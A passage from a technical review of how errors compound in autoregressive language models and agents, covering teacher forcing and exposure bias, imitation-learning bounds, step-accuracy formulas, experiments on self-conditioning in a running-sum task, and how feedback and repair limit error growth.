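TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. Suppose the excess loss is 0.001 nats per token (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). Over 100 tokens the divergence is 0.1, so the total variation distance is at most √0.05, or 0.224. Over 1,000 tokens the divergence is 1, and the limit is √0.5, or 0.707. If a check passes 90% of the reference texts, it must pass at least 67.6% of the model's 100-token texts and at least 19.3% of its 1,000-token texts. From 2,000 tokens on, the limit is 1 or more and guarantees nothing.

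The true distance can be close to this limit. A model might match the reference source perfectly, except for a small chance at each step of producing a token the source would never write. If this adds 0.001 nats per token to its loss, 9.5% of its 100-token texts and 63.2% of its 1,000-token texts contain such a token. Those percentages are also the total variation distances. They stay the same whether the model recovers after the stray token or produces nonsense, because a text with one stray token already counts as different.

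Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss on human writing, so an evaluator can't calculate a model's excess loss from its measured loss. Comparing two models on the same text shows only the difference between their excess losses. The guarantee also covers only text sampled from the model's own probabilities, and software often changes those probabilities before it picks a token.

### Imitating an expert over a long task

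How much an error matters depends on what happens afterwards. Researchers have studied this most in imitation learning, where a program learns to act from recordings of an expert. The simplest method, behavior cloning, trains the program to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. Amo Alonso and Pavone treat behavior cloning as teacher forcing applied to actions, since the expert's action always determines what comes next in the recording.

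In 2010, Ross and Bagnell published a worst-case bound for this method. Suppose a task has H steps, each worth up to one point, and the program's action differs from the expert's on an average fraction ε of the steps in the expert's own runs. The chance of any difference during a run is at most εH. A single difference can lose at most H points, so the expected loss is at most εH². With ε at 0.001, the bound is 10 points out of 100 for a 100-step task and all 1,000 points for a 1,000-step task. Ross and Bagnell also constructed a three-state example in which the loss does grow with the square of H. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains this growth as an inability to recover after a mistake.

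One way to reduce the loss is dataset aggregation, or DAgger, which lets the program act during training and asks the expert what to do in the situations the program reaches. If an expert who took over after any single wrong action would lose at most μ points because of that action, DAgger's loss grows in proportion to μH instead of H².

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the quadratic growth is often avoidable without that help. They analyze behavior cloning that minimizes log loss, the measure used to train language models, instead of counting wrong actions. Let R be the most points a whole run can earn, n the number of recorded runs, and |Π| the number of policies, or rules for acting, that training can choose among. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the expected loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no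 more than

8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n

The number of steps H doesn't appear. Like the exact-match argument, the proof relies on the fact that the program and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is the same whichever of them is acting.

The loss can still depend on H through the other terms. If the task gives a point per step, R equals H and the loss grows linearly with length. If the program has separate parameters for each step, the logarithm of |Π| also grows with H. Language models avoid this because they use the same parameters at every step. The result also assumes that the set of policies includes the expert's and that training finds the policy with the lowest log loss. If the expert sometimes acts at random, the loss falls more slowly as n increases. If such a task also gives a point per step, the number of recorded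 runs needed may again grow with the square of H.

This is consistent with the Pinsker example, where the excess loss per token stayed the same as the text got longer. In Foster and colleagues' result, n full-length runs limit how much the program's whole runs differ from the expert's. Longer runs contain more examples, so the error per step has to shrink as runs get longer.

Foster and colleagues gave each imitator the same network design as its expert and adjusted the points so that the total didn't grow with length. For a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the loss stayed about level or fell slightly as runs got longer. The loss did rise with length in a text task where small transformers had to close a series of open brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this rise to the expert needing a more complex network for longer strings of brackets.

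Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) consider teacher forcing a more serious problem. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, they argue that tiny errors cascade, that the error bound grows faster than the length of the text, and that a model trained only on correct prefixes never learns to recover. Their position paper doesn't measure this effect. Foster and colleagues show that teacher forcing doesn't necessarily lead to faster-than-linear growth. Their result doesn't settle whether models recover, because the proof counts everything after the first disagreement as lost.

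### Measuring the gap on generated text

To test whether a model predicts worse after its own words, an evaluator needs to know what should come next in text the model generated, which has no human-written continuation to compare against. A larger model can provide this reference. In distillation, developers train a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher" model, and the teacher can compute next-token probabilities after any prefix, including one the student generated.

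Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026), in *DISTILLLENS*, use a measure of this kind that Arora and colleagues proposed in 2022. Let ε(l) be the student's average divergence from the teacher per token, over l tokens, when the teacher generated the prefixes. Let R(l) be the total divergence over l tokens when the student generated them. The excess accumulated error is

(R(l) − l ε(l)) / (l ε(l)) × 100%

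If the student diverges by 0.10 nats per token on the teacher's prefixes, the expected total over 50 tokens is 5 nats. If the total on its own prefixes is 6 nats, the excess is 20%. Subtracting the expected error leaves the part due to self-generated text. Dhakal and colleagues found less excess error when they trained the student to match the teacher's intermediate layers as well as its final output.

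*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) makes a similar comparison for models that handle both images and text, using 1,000 examples with responses longer than 100 tokens. The gap between the two kinds of prefix widened as the responses got longer. A large gap doesn't necessarily mean the text is bad, because the reference is only the larger model's prediction, and that model may also continue poorly after a poor prefix.

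*MemDLM* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked answer and fill in tokens over several rounds. It measures the loss once with visible tokens the model generated and once with visible tokens from the reference answer, then divides the first by the second. This ratio rose steeply during generation. It probably overstates how much the model's own tokens harm its later predictions, because the target is always the reference answer, so a model that has started a different but equally good answer will also have a high loss.

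*Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli, 2025) gives the clearest numbers, which come from audio. It tests models trained to turn noisy speech into clean speech, with both represented as discrete tokens. The models receive the noisy recording as an outside input, so the test is more like simulating the tank with its heater log than like writing a story. The table gives word error rates in percent, calculated by comparing automatic transcripts of the model's output and of the original clean speech. The last column is for models that don't use earlier outputs.

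| Token type | Correct earlier tokens | Own earlier tokens | Own tokens, after extra training | No earlier tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EnCodec | 18.29 | 37.50 | 23.97 | 30.21 |
| EnCodec with Vocos | 15.79 | 32.75 | 21.69 | 22.04 |
| DAC | 27.32 | 55.96 | 31.69 | 31.18 |
| WavLM | 20.81 | 27.73 | 22.77 | 22.39 |

For three of the four token types, the error rate about doubled when the model had to use its own earlier tokens. Five final training passes through the data without teacher forcing removed most of the gap. EnCodec and DAC had larger gaps, which Della Libera and colleagues attribute to needing several tokens for each instant of sound. The estimated sound quality hardly changed, from 3.17 to 3.15 for EnCodec, even though more of the words were wrong.

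Teacher-forced scores would also have misled anyone choosing between designs. By those scores, using earlier tokens helps with all four token types. But when the models had to use their own tokens, using earlier tokens made the results worse for all four. Even after the extra training, it helped only the two EnCodec versions.

Discrete tokens therefore don't always prevent a large gap. Della Libera and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the effect may be small for text.

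### How teacher forcing can hide a failure to plan

Bachmann and Nagarajan argued in 2024 that teacher forcing can do more harm than exposure bias alone. Their example, which Thankaraj and colleagues describe and test, is a star graph. Several separate paths lead out from one starting point. The prompt lists the graph's connections and names the start and the goal, and the model has to write the path between them.

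Only the first move is hard, because the model has to work out which branch leads to the goal. After that, each point has only one onward connection, so the model can look up the next point in the list. During training, the correct first move is already in the prefix when the model predicts the rest, so it can get the later points right by looking them up and receives little training signal for planning ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's cues.

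Thankaraj and colleagues trained models on 200,000 examples and tested them on 5,000 new ones. With ordinary training, the models found the right path 50% of the time with two branches, 20% with five, and 5% with twenty, the same rates as guessing the first move. Suppose such a model has to write four points after the start of a twenty-branch graph. Its average teacher-forced accuracy would be 76%, because it gets the first point right 5% of the time and the other three every time.

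The accuracy at each position would make the problem obvious, but an average over a long text can hide it almost completely. A guess among twenty equally likely options has a loss of about 3 nats. In a text of 1,000 tokens, that adds only 0.003 nats to the average loss, even if the rest of the text depends on the guess.

This failure happens at the first move, unlike the tank model's growing error. It doesn't come from a limit on what the models can represent. Thankaraj and colleagues used the same kind of model and teacher forcing, but in some of the training texts they inserted part of the later path before the first move. On graphs with short paths, the models found the right path every time, even with twenty branches. With two branches and longer paths, they still only guessed in ordinary generation, but got 91% right when they first generated their own intermediate goal.

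## From the accuracy of one step to success on a long task

The chance that a model generates a text without error is the product of its chances of getting each token right. The same is true of an agent whose steps are whole actions, such as editing a file. If every step succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n steps succeed is pⁿ.

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of its 100-step tasks. Setting pⁿ to one half gives the 50% length, the number of steps that the agent completes half the time:

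n = ln(0.5)/ln(p) ≈ 0.69/(1 − p)

| Step accuracy | Success over 100 steps | 50% length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

Some researchers use this formula to argue that long outputs must fail. Others point out that each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the 50% length about ten times as long, as the last column shows.

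### Four premises

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the formula as an illustration and say what it takes for granted. Spelled out, there are four premises:

- Accuracy is the same at every step.
- Steps are independent, so an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another.
- The agent never repairs an error.
- A single error makes the whole task fail.

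The formula can hold even if the steps aren't independent, as long as each step succeeds with probability p whenever all earlier steps have succeeded. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this fact to prove a lower bound of the same form for systems that check each intermediate result. They call this bound a worst case because a system that can repair errors may do better.

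But an evaluator usually knows only the average step accuracy over many tasks, and then dependence between steps matters. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half its tasks and 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average is 99%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks, not the 37% given by the formula. It still completes half of 1,000-step tasks, while the formula gives 0.004%.

The fourth premise often fails too. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered one step in correct written solutions, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. By the paper's main classification, 45% of the continuations reached the right answer without mentioning the error, 27% corrected it, and 28% carried it through to a wrong answer. A simpler rule-based classification put the last figure at 43%, so by either count most of the errors didn't lead to a wrong answer.

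### LeCun's argument and the key-token reply

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied the formula to language models in 2023. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) defines e as the probability that any token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. He concludes that models which generate one token after another "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". LeCun repeated the argument at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

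This definition makes the no-repair premise true automatically. If a model makes a false start, withdraws it and finishes correctly, the text never left the set of correct answers, so the false start doesn't count towards e. But this e is much harder to measure than the rate of visible mistakes, and there is no obvious reason for it to be constant.

The formula also doesn't limit how small e can be. A 1,000-token answer would be correct half the time if e were 0.0007, and 99% of the time if it were 0.00001. The success rate still falls exponentially with length, but the fall may become noticeable only in texts longer than anyone needs.

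Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that tokens are not equally risky. They cite studies in which only 5% to 10% of tokens depended strongly on distant context. These key tokens include factual claims and logical connections. Grammar and nearby words largely determine the rest, which should get easier as the text gets longer. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore use two error rates:

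P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

k is the number of key tokens, e_key is their error rate, and e_non is the much lower error rate of the other tokens. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens has 90 key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the other tokens are always right. The whole text is correct 40% of the time. If all 1,000 tokens had an error rate of 1%, it would be correct 0.004% of the time.

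Most of that improvement comes from having fewer total errors. If the average error rate stays at 1% and all the errors fall on the 90 key tokens, those tokens have an error rate of 11%. The chance of a correct text is then 0.0025%, slightly lower than before. Concentrating errors at certain positions doesn't help unless it also makes them rarer or puts more of them in the same texts.

The decay is still exponential if key tokens remain 9% of the text. A 10,000-token text would have 900 of them, and its chance of being correct would be about 0.01%. For the decay to be slower, Arbuzov and colleagues need k to grow more slowly than n. If k levels off, as they think it may for some tasks, reliability stops falling with length. They offer this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates on one benchmark.

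They also cite majority voting as evidence. In majority voting, a model answers the same question several times and the software keeps the most common answer. This raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems. They say that uniform compounding would produce many failures instead of a better answer. But the gain is compatible with LeCun's formula, because if 37% of attempts are right and the wrong ones all give different answers, the right answer is still the most common.

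Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but treats whether it describes real systems as an empirical question. If a model that allows for recoverable errors fits the data better than (1 − e)ⁿ, the argument is wrong about those systems.

### The running-sum task

Sinha and colleagues tested the first two premises with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. Their prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model is given one word and has to add its number to a running total, then output the new total without writing out its working. If the first three words are "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64), the correct totals are 88, 57 and −7.

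They measured task accuracy, the share of runs with no error so far, and turn accuracy, the share of runs in which the model correctly updates its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. If the model outputs 67 instead of 57 and then 3 instead of −7, the third turn counts as correct for turn accuracy, because 67 − 64 is 3.

A running total has a coefficient of 1 on its previous value, so an old error doesn't shrink over later steps. Sinha and colleagues chose a wide range of numbers to make it unlikely that a second error would cancel the first. Task accuracy also counts a run as failed from its first error onward. The design therefore nearly satisfies the last two premises, and the premises left to test are constant accuracy and independence.

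The experiment used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, with 100 runs for each model. All except the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have stayed above 50% until turn 69. Its accuracy on turns with no earlier errors must therefore have averaged below about 95.5% over the first 15 turns.

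First-turn accuracy somewhat overstates how well the models handle a typical step, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number. Later turns require addition, often with three-digit totals. Sinha and colleagues tested lookup and two-number addition separately, and the models were nearly perfect at both over many turns. When the models were given each number directly and only had to keep the total, accuracy declined slowly, and less than in the full task. The difficulty seems to come from doing the lookup while also keeping a total.

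### Error-free and error-filled histories

Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on, so the premise of constant accuracy failed. The longer input might have made the task harder, or the model's earlier mistakes might have made new ones more likely, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

In an ordinary run, these causes are hard to separate because the number of earlier errors usually grows with the length of the input. Sinha and colleagues therefore replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

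A test with an error-free history is close to a one-step test, because the evaluator supplies the correct earlier totals. An ordinary run, in which the model continues from its own totals, is closer to free-run simulation. Error-filled histories imitate an ordinary run, except that the evaluator controls the number of errors.

Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even with an error-free history, so earlier errors can't have caused that drop. They attributed it to context length, although the larger totals may have contributed. Comparing error-free and error-filled histories at turn 100 keeps the length and format the same. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, which is the evidence for self-conditioning.

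Length alone reduced accuracy less in larger models. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, had almost perfect accuracy at turn 100 when the history was correct. But their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors, which a test using only correct histories would not have shown.

After an error in the running-sum task, the model carries the wrong total forward and also becomes more likely to make a new error in the next update. This second effect, self-conditioning, is exposure bias on the scale of whole answers. The water-tank formula has no such effect, because its coefficients stay the same however wrong its earlier outputs are.

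Self-conditioning cannot explain why Qwen3-32B's task accuracy fell below 50% so soon. A single error fails the task, as it does when text has to match a correct answer exactly, and the history before the first error is always correct. One-step tests on correct histories could therefore in principle have predicted the drop if they had covered each of the first 15 turns. Self-conditioning affects success only on tasks that an agent can still complete after an error.

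Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning is a side effect of training models to produce likely continuations. A model infers from correct examples in its input what kind of answer should come next, and it may use its own wrong answers the same way. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) supports the idea that models treat earlier answers as evidence. It reports that a model's answer to one question influenced its answers to others, and that removing a single direction from each model's internal representation eliminated this influence in all 22 models tested.

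An earlier sign came from arithmetic. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so mistakes elsewhere in the answer shouldn't affect it. But in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) found that supplying the correct earlier digits made models much more confident in the correct last digit. For products of two five-digit numbers, the average probability that Llama 2-13B gave to that digit rose from 0.13 to 0.43. Errors in the model's own digits may not fully explain this rise. On the one product they examined in detail, the Llama models often ended the answer too early, and supplying the digits prevented that.

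### Thinking before each answer

A thinking model generates intermediate reasoning before its answer. In the running-sum task, the software deleted this reasoning from the history after each turn and kept only the answers. At turn 100, Qwen3 models in thinking mode were about equally accurate no matter how many of the earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were.

Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Training by trial and error may make a model concentrate on getting the answer right instead of continuing the pattern. Deleting the old reasoning may make each turn more independent. When they read the models' reasoning, they found no references to earlier answers. The models were probably recomputing the total from the words in the earlier turns. If so, the models weren't using their own previous outputs, and the comparison with free-run simulation doesn't fit.

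Written reasoning did not always prevent self-conditioning. Gemma3 models told to reason step by step still self-conditioned when Sinha and colleagues gave them artificial histories that included the reasoning. Telling models to check their earlier totals helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

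Keeping only the most recent turns in the input helped a non-thinking Gemma3 model, because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. *LEAD* (2026) reports a related result on long puzzles and algorithms, where isolating each reasoning step improved reliability more than shortening the input did. Many agent tasks don't allow either method, since an early decision in a programming task may still matter hundreds of steps later.

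The evidence for self-conditioning in realistic agent tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and looked for agents that repeated earlier mistakes. They judged that 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These judgments are subjective, and they can't show that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones, because there was no error-free version of each history for comparison.

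### Tests on newer models

Several 2026 studies test related effects, some on much newer models, but none of them repeats the running-sum experiment on a current frontier model.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models difficult problems with incorrect draft solutions and told them to check each draft before solving the problem. The table shows percentage accuracy on 13 competition mathematics problems from 2025.

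| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

Thinking therefore doesn't protect a model from every kind of error in its context. Qwen3-32B lost more than 20 points here, although Qwen3 thinking models were unaffected in the running-sum task. This may be because a model can ignore an old total but has been told to examine the draft. The drafts came from other models and addressed the same problem, so this isn't a direct test of self-conditioning. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost only a few points, and on another set of problems from the same competition they lost less than one point when given a single draft.

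In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) report larger losses for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the conversation already contained a wrong answer to the same question, performance dropped by 38% on spatial-reasoning problems and 40% on coding problems. Small open models did worse the more often the same mistake appeared. The coding result comes from 50 problems that each model had already failed once, so it probably overstates the effect on ordinary problems.

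The closest follow-up to the running-sum task is by Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It tests Qwen3-8B without thinking on 400 ledger entries. For each entry, the model has to increase a counter by one, copy a code, add two numbers, and report whether the code has appeared before. Serval scored these parts separately over 20 runs:

- The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps.
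- The error rate for copying the code and adding the numbers stayed near 0.4% per step, though the data don't rule out a modest rise.
- The chance of a first error in recognizing repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

Even the last change doesn't necessarily mean the model was getting worse. The longest gaps between repeated codes could occur only late in a run, and at the shorter gaps the model didn't miss more codes in the second half. But it did mistake many more new codes for old ones. A single figure for step accuracy would have hidden all these differences.

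Serval also added 10 to one of the model's counter values partway through each of 20 runs, and the model continued from the wrong value every time. This differs from self-conditioning because each later increase of one was correct. The error stayed at 10, as free-run error does in a system with coefficient 1. When Serval supplied the correct count before each later entry, the model returned to it within two steps, much as a new measurement would correct a simulated tank.

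In both tasks the running value exists only in the text, so correcting the history also corrects the value. An agent's error may also be in a file or database, and a corrected history may then be false. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested the effect of such a correction on GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They used 319 saved runs in which another model had entered a wrong value in a planning grid. When they rewrote the history to show the correct entry but left the wrong value in the grid, the share of upcoming entries that the new model got right fell from 50% to 44%. When they kept the error in the history and added a note with the correct value, the share was 66%, compared with 51% with an uninformative note.

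Longer tasks remain harder for recent models. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next. As the number of stages grew to 13, GPT-6 Astra's score fell to about a fifth of its score on short sequences. The score fell less when the model worked through the Codex command-line harness. These results don't show whether accuracy per stage fell, because even a constant error rate per stage would lower the score on longer sequences.

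### Small differences near the ceiling

Sinha and colleagues draw a more optimistic lesson from the same formula. When step accuracy is already high, a gain that looks negligible on a short test can greatly increase the length of task a model completes. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point and raises the 50% length from 69 steps to 693. Near the ceiling, a small gain Δp adds about

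0.69 Δp/(1 − p)²

steps to the 50% length. The same gain is therefore worth 100 times as many steps at 99.9% as at 99%. Test scores can seem to level off while the length of task that models complete grows exponentially.

The exact figures depend on assumptions that Sinha and colleagues' experiments contradict, but their measurements support the general point without the formula. Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models had almost the same accuracy on the first turn, yet the larger ones completed clearly more turns before making an error.

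They found much bigger differences when they gave thinking models many words at once and looked for the longest list each could add correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column of the table shows the constant step accuracy that would give the same result under the formula.

| Model | Longest list | Equivalent step accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | 99.95% |
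| Grok 4 | 384 words | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 99.81% |

GPT-5 handled a list 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but their equivalent step accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. A short test could easily miss this difference. In 100 separate steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro would make about 0.2 errors on average and GPT-5 about 0.01, so both would most likely score 100%.

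## What feedback from tools and the environment changes

In the running-sum task, a model gets no outside feedback when its total is wrong, but an agent fixing a program usually gets feedback on its mistakes. If it edits the wrong line, the harness runs the program's tests and adds the real failure message to the model's input, and the agent can then change the line back. A free-run simulation can't be corrected this way, because it receives no measurements after the starting values. This is the main limit of comparing an agent's run to a free run.

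### Real observations of self-made situations

Free-run simulation differs from one-step prediction in two ways. The model receives its own predictions instead of measurements, and it predicts from a situation that its earlier outputs led to instead of one from a recorded run. For an agent, these differences can occur separately.

| Case | What the model receives at each step | What led to the present situation |
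| --- | --- | --- |
| One-step-ahead prediction | Measured outputs | The recorded run |
| Free-run simulation | Its own predictions, with recorded external inputs | Its own earlier predictions |
| Text generation without tools | Its own earlier tokens | Its own earlier tokens |
| Agent scored on a recording | Real observations from the recording | Another person's or agent's actions |
| Agent acting live | Real observations of the current environment | Its own earlier actions |

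A live agent receives real observations of situations that its own actions created, a combination that neither one-step prediction nor free-run simulation has. If the agent deletes a file the program needs, the next error message is accurate, but the recorded run contains no such message because whoever made the recording never deleted that file.

An agent may therefore do worse live than on a recording, but for a different reason than the tank model. The tank model goes wrong because the temperatures it receives drift away from the real ones. The agent still receives true observations, but it meets situations that the recording didn't cover, such as a half-broken program. It may also do better live, because it can repair its errors.

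Even with feedback from tools and the environment, a live agent's input includes text that the model generated, such as its commands, plans and notes, so self-conditioning can still occur.

A loop without outside input does not always drift, either. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) repeatedly fed a language model its own last output. The texts settled around a stable meaning when the instruction was to paraphrase, but never settled when it was to negate. Tacheny measured this with a program that turns sentences into vectors. The paraphrasing loop resembles a linear system with a coefficient below 1. But a text that has stopped changing may still be wrong, and the loop brings in no information that could reveal the error.

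### How measurements stop error growth

Engineers use an observer to estimate a quantity continuously from an imperfect model and a stream of measurements. The observer runs the model alongside the real system and moves its estimate part of the way towards each new measurement.

Suppose a system follows y[k] = 1.05y[k−1] + u[k−1], and the model has exactly the right equation but a starting value that is wrong by 1. In free run, the error grows by a factor of 1.05 per step and reaches about 131 after 100 steps. An observer with a correction gain of 0.3 computes

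ŷ[k] = 1.05 ŷ[k−1] + u[k−1] + 0.3 (y[k−1] − ŷ[k−1])

Subtracting the system's equation gives the error e[k] = ŷ[k] − y[k]:

e[k] = (1.05 − 0.3) e[k−1] = 0.75 e[k−1]

The error now shrinks by a quarter at every step and falls below 0.06 after ten steps. This change comes only from the measurements, since the system is still unstable and the model hasn't improved.

The observer also helps when the model itself is wrong. If the model adds a new error of 0.5 at every step, the free-run error reaches about 1,305 after 100 steps, while the observer's error never exceeds 0.5/(1 − 0.75), or 2.

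The observer's equation is free-run simulation when the gain is 0 and becomes one-step-ahead prediction when the gain is 1.05, which cancels out the old estimate. The two methods are therefore the ends of a range, and how far a system is from a free run depends on how strongly measurements correct it.

Feedback has to be frequent, prompt and accurate to work this well. In the example:

- If a measurement arrives only every sixth step, the error still shrinks overall, but if it arrives every seventh step, the error slowly grows.
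- If each correction comes four steps late, the error still dies out, but if it comes five steps late, the estimate swings back and forth by larger and larger amounts.
- If the sensor always reads 1 too high, the estimate settles 1.2 too high and stays there.

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, model an AI agent's run as a feedback loop. Observations, memory, tool outputs and goals feed into the next action, and any of them may arrive late. They find that combining delays, switches between strategies and changes to the controller can make the loop unstable even if each would be harmless alone.

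Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey systems in which a language model supervises physical equipment. They treat the model's thinking time as a delay and a failed call as lost data. When a call fails, the last setting stays in force. They treat a hallucination, a plausible but false output, as a disturbance of limited size. If the equipment's own controller can absorb limited disturbances, the whole system should stay within limits. The assumption that the disturbance is limited is harder to defend for an agent with access to a company's files, because one wrong command can delete a database.

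An observer also applies its correction automatically, whereas an agent has to work out what an observation means and what to do about it. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how fresh observations affect Qwen3-14B on simulated household tasks. They gave the agent an outdated or missing observation, then compared runs continued from the same point with and without a fresh one. A fresh observation could turn a failure into a success, but it could also derail a run that would otherwise have succeeded. A correct measurement never does this in a noise-free observer with a sensible gain. When Xiao and colleagues trained a small program to decide when to request a fresh observation, success rose from 70.3% to 73.3% across 300 test runs, a net gain of nine runs.

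What the feedback contains also matters. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) tested models on translating English requirements into a formal language for rules about timing. In all four conditions that compared kinds of feedback, pointing out the specific error worked better than telling the model to try again. Four of the stronger models reached 98.0% to 99.2% accuracy with feedback, needing fewer than one feedback message for every two requirements. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, improved by only one percentage point despite frequent feedback.

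### A model of breaking and repair

Many agent errors have no size that could grow or shrink. For example, a program either passes its tests or doesn't. A simple model of such cases has two states, right and wrong.

Suppose that at each step, work that is right becomes wrong with probability b, and work that is wrong becomes right with probability r. Let w[k] be the chance that the work is wrong after step k. Then either it was right and broke, or it was wrong and stayed wrong:

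w[k] = b (1 − w[k−1]) + (1 − r) w[k−1] = b + (1 − b − r) w[k−1]

This has the same form as the recursion for free-run error, with 1 − b − r as the coefficient. If the work starts out right, repeated substitution gives

w[k] = b/(b + r) × (1 − (1 − b − r)ᵏ)

With a break rate of 2% and a repair rate of 50%, the coefficient is 0.48, so w[k] settles within a few steps at 0.02/0.52, which means 3.8% of steps end in a wrong state. Yet 87% of 100-step runs (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) contain at least one error. An evaluator who fails a run for any error would report 13% success, while one who checks only the final result would report 96%.

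| Repair rate per step | Average steps until repair | Chance the work is wrong after 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | Never repaired | 87% |
| 5% | 20 | 29% |
| 20% | 5 | 9% |
| 50% | 2 | 3.8% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 2.2% |

Even a 5% repair rate cuts the chance of a wrong final result by about two thirds. The chance of error also levels off as the run gets longer, so the chance of success no longer decays exponentially.

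Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the same algebra in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* to describe models that retry a question after seeing their previous answer. They measure how often a model keeps a right answer (1 − b) and how often it fixes a wrong one (r). From the results of one retry, they predict accuracy over five retries, and they report close fits for eight models on eight sets of questions. The models receive no new information between attempts and sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones, so accuracy levels off. With a perfect checker that keeps every right answer, b is zero and accuracy approaches 100%.

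For agents, the model's weak point is its assumption that b and r stay constant. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of four lengths and found that success often fell faster than independent errors would predict. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. If errors were independent, it would have completed 0.758⁴, or 33%, of tasks about four times as long, but it completed 22%. The paper's explanation is that agents tend to persist in their errors, which would mean that the repair rate falls as an error gets older. The longer tasks may also have been harder at each step. Success didn't always fall with length, since the average across the ten models rose from 50.5% on long tasks to 52.1% on very long ones.

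### Errors that no later step can undo

Suppose now that a tenth of the errors are fatal, so no later step can repair them. In the example, each step taken while the work is right then has a 0.2% chance of a fatal error, and about 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 82%, of 100-step runs avoid one. About 80% end with the work right, because a few of the runs without a fatal error still contain an ordinary error at the end.

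Survival again decays exponentially, but more slowly. About 14% of runs survive 1,000 steps, and half survive to about 350 steps, compared with 34 steps if the agent could repair nothing. Raising the repair rate for ordinary errors from 50% to 100% leaves survival over 100 steps at 82%, so further gains have to come from making fewer fatal errors.

Other damage develops only if an error goes uncorrected. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a three-state model. At each step, clean work has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and contaminated work has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. Without repair, only about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If contaminated work also has a 25% chance of being repaired at each step, about 60% survive. Quick repair therefore helps if the agent hasn't yet acted on a false belief, but it can't undo a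 payment already sent to the wrong person.

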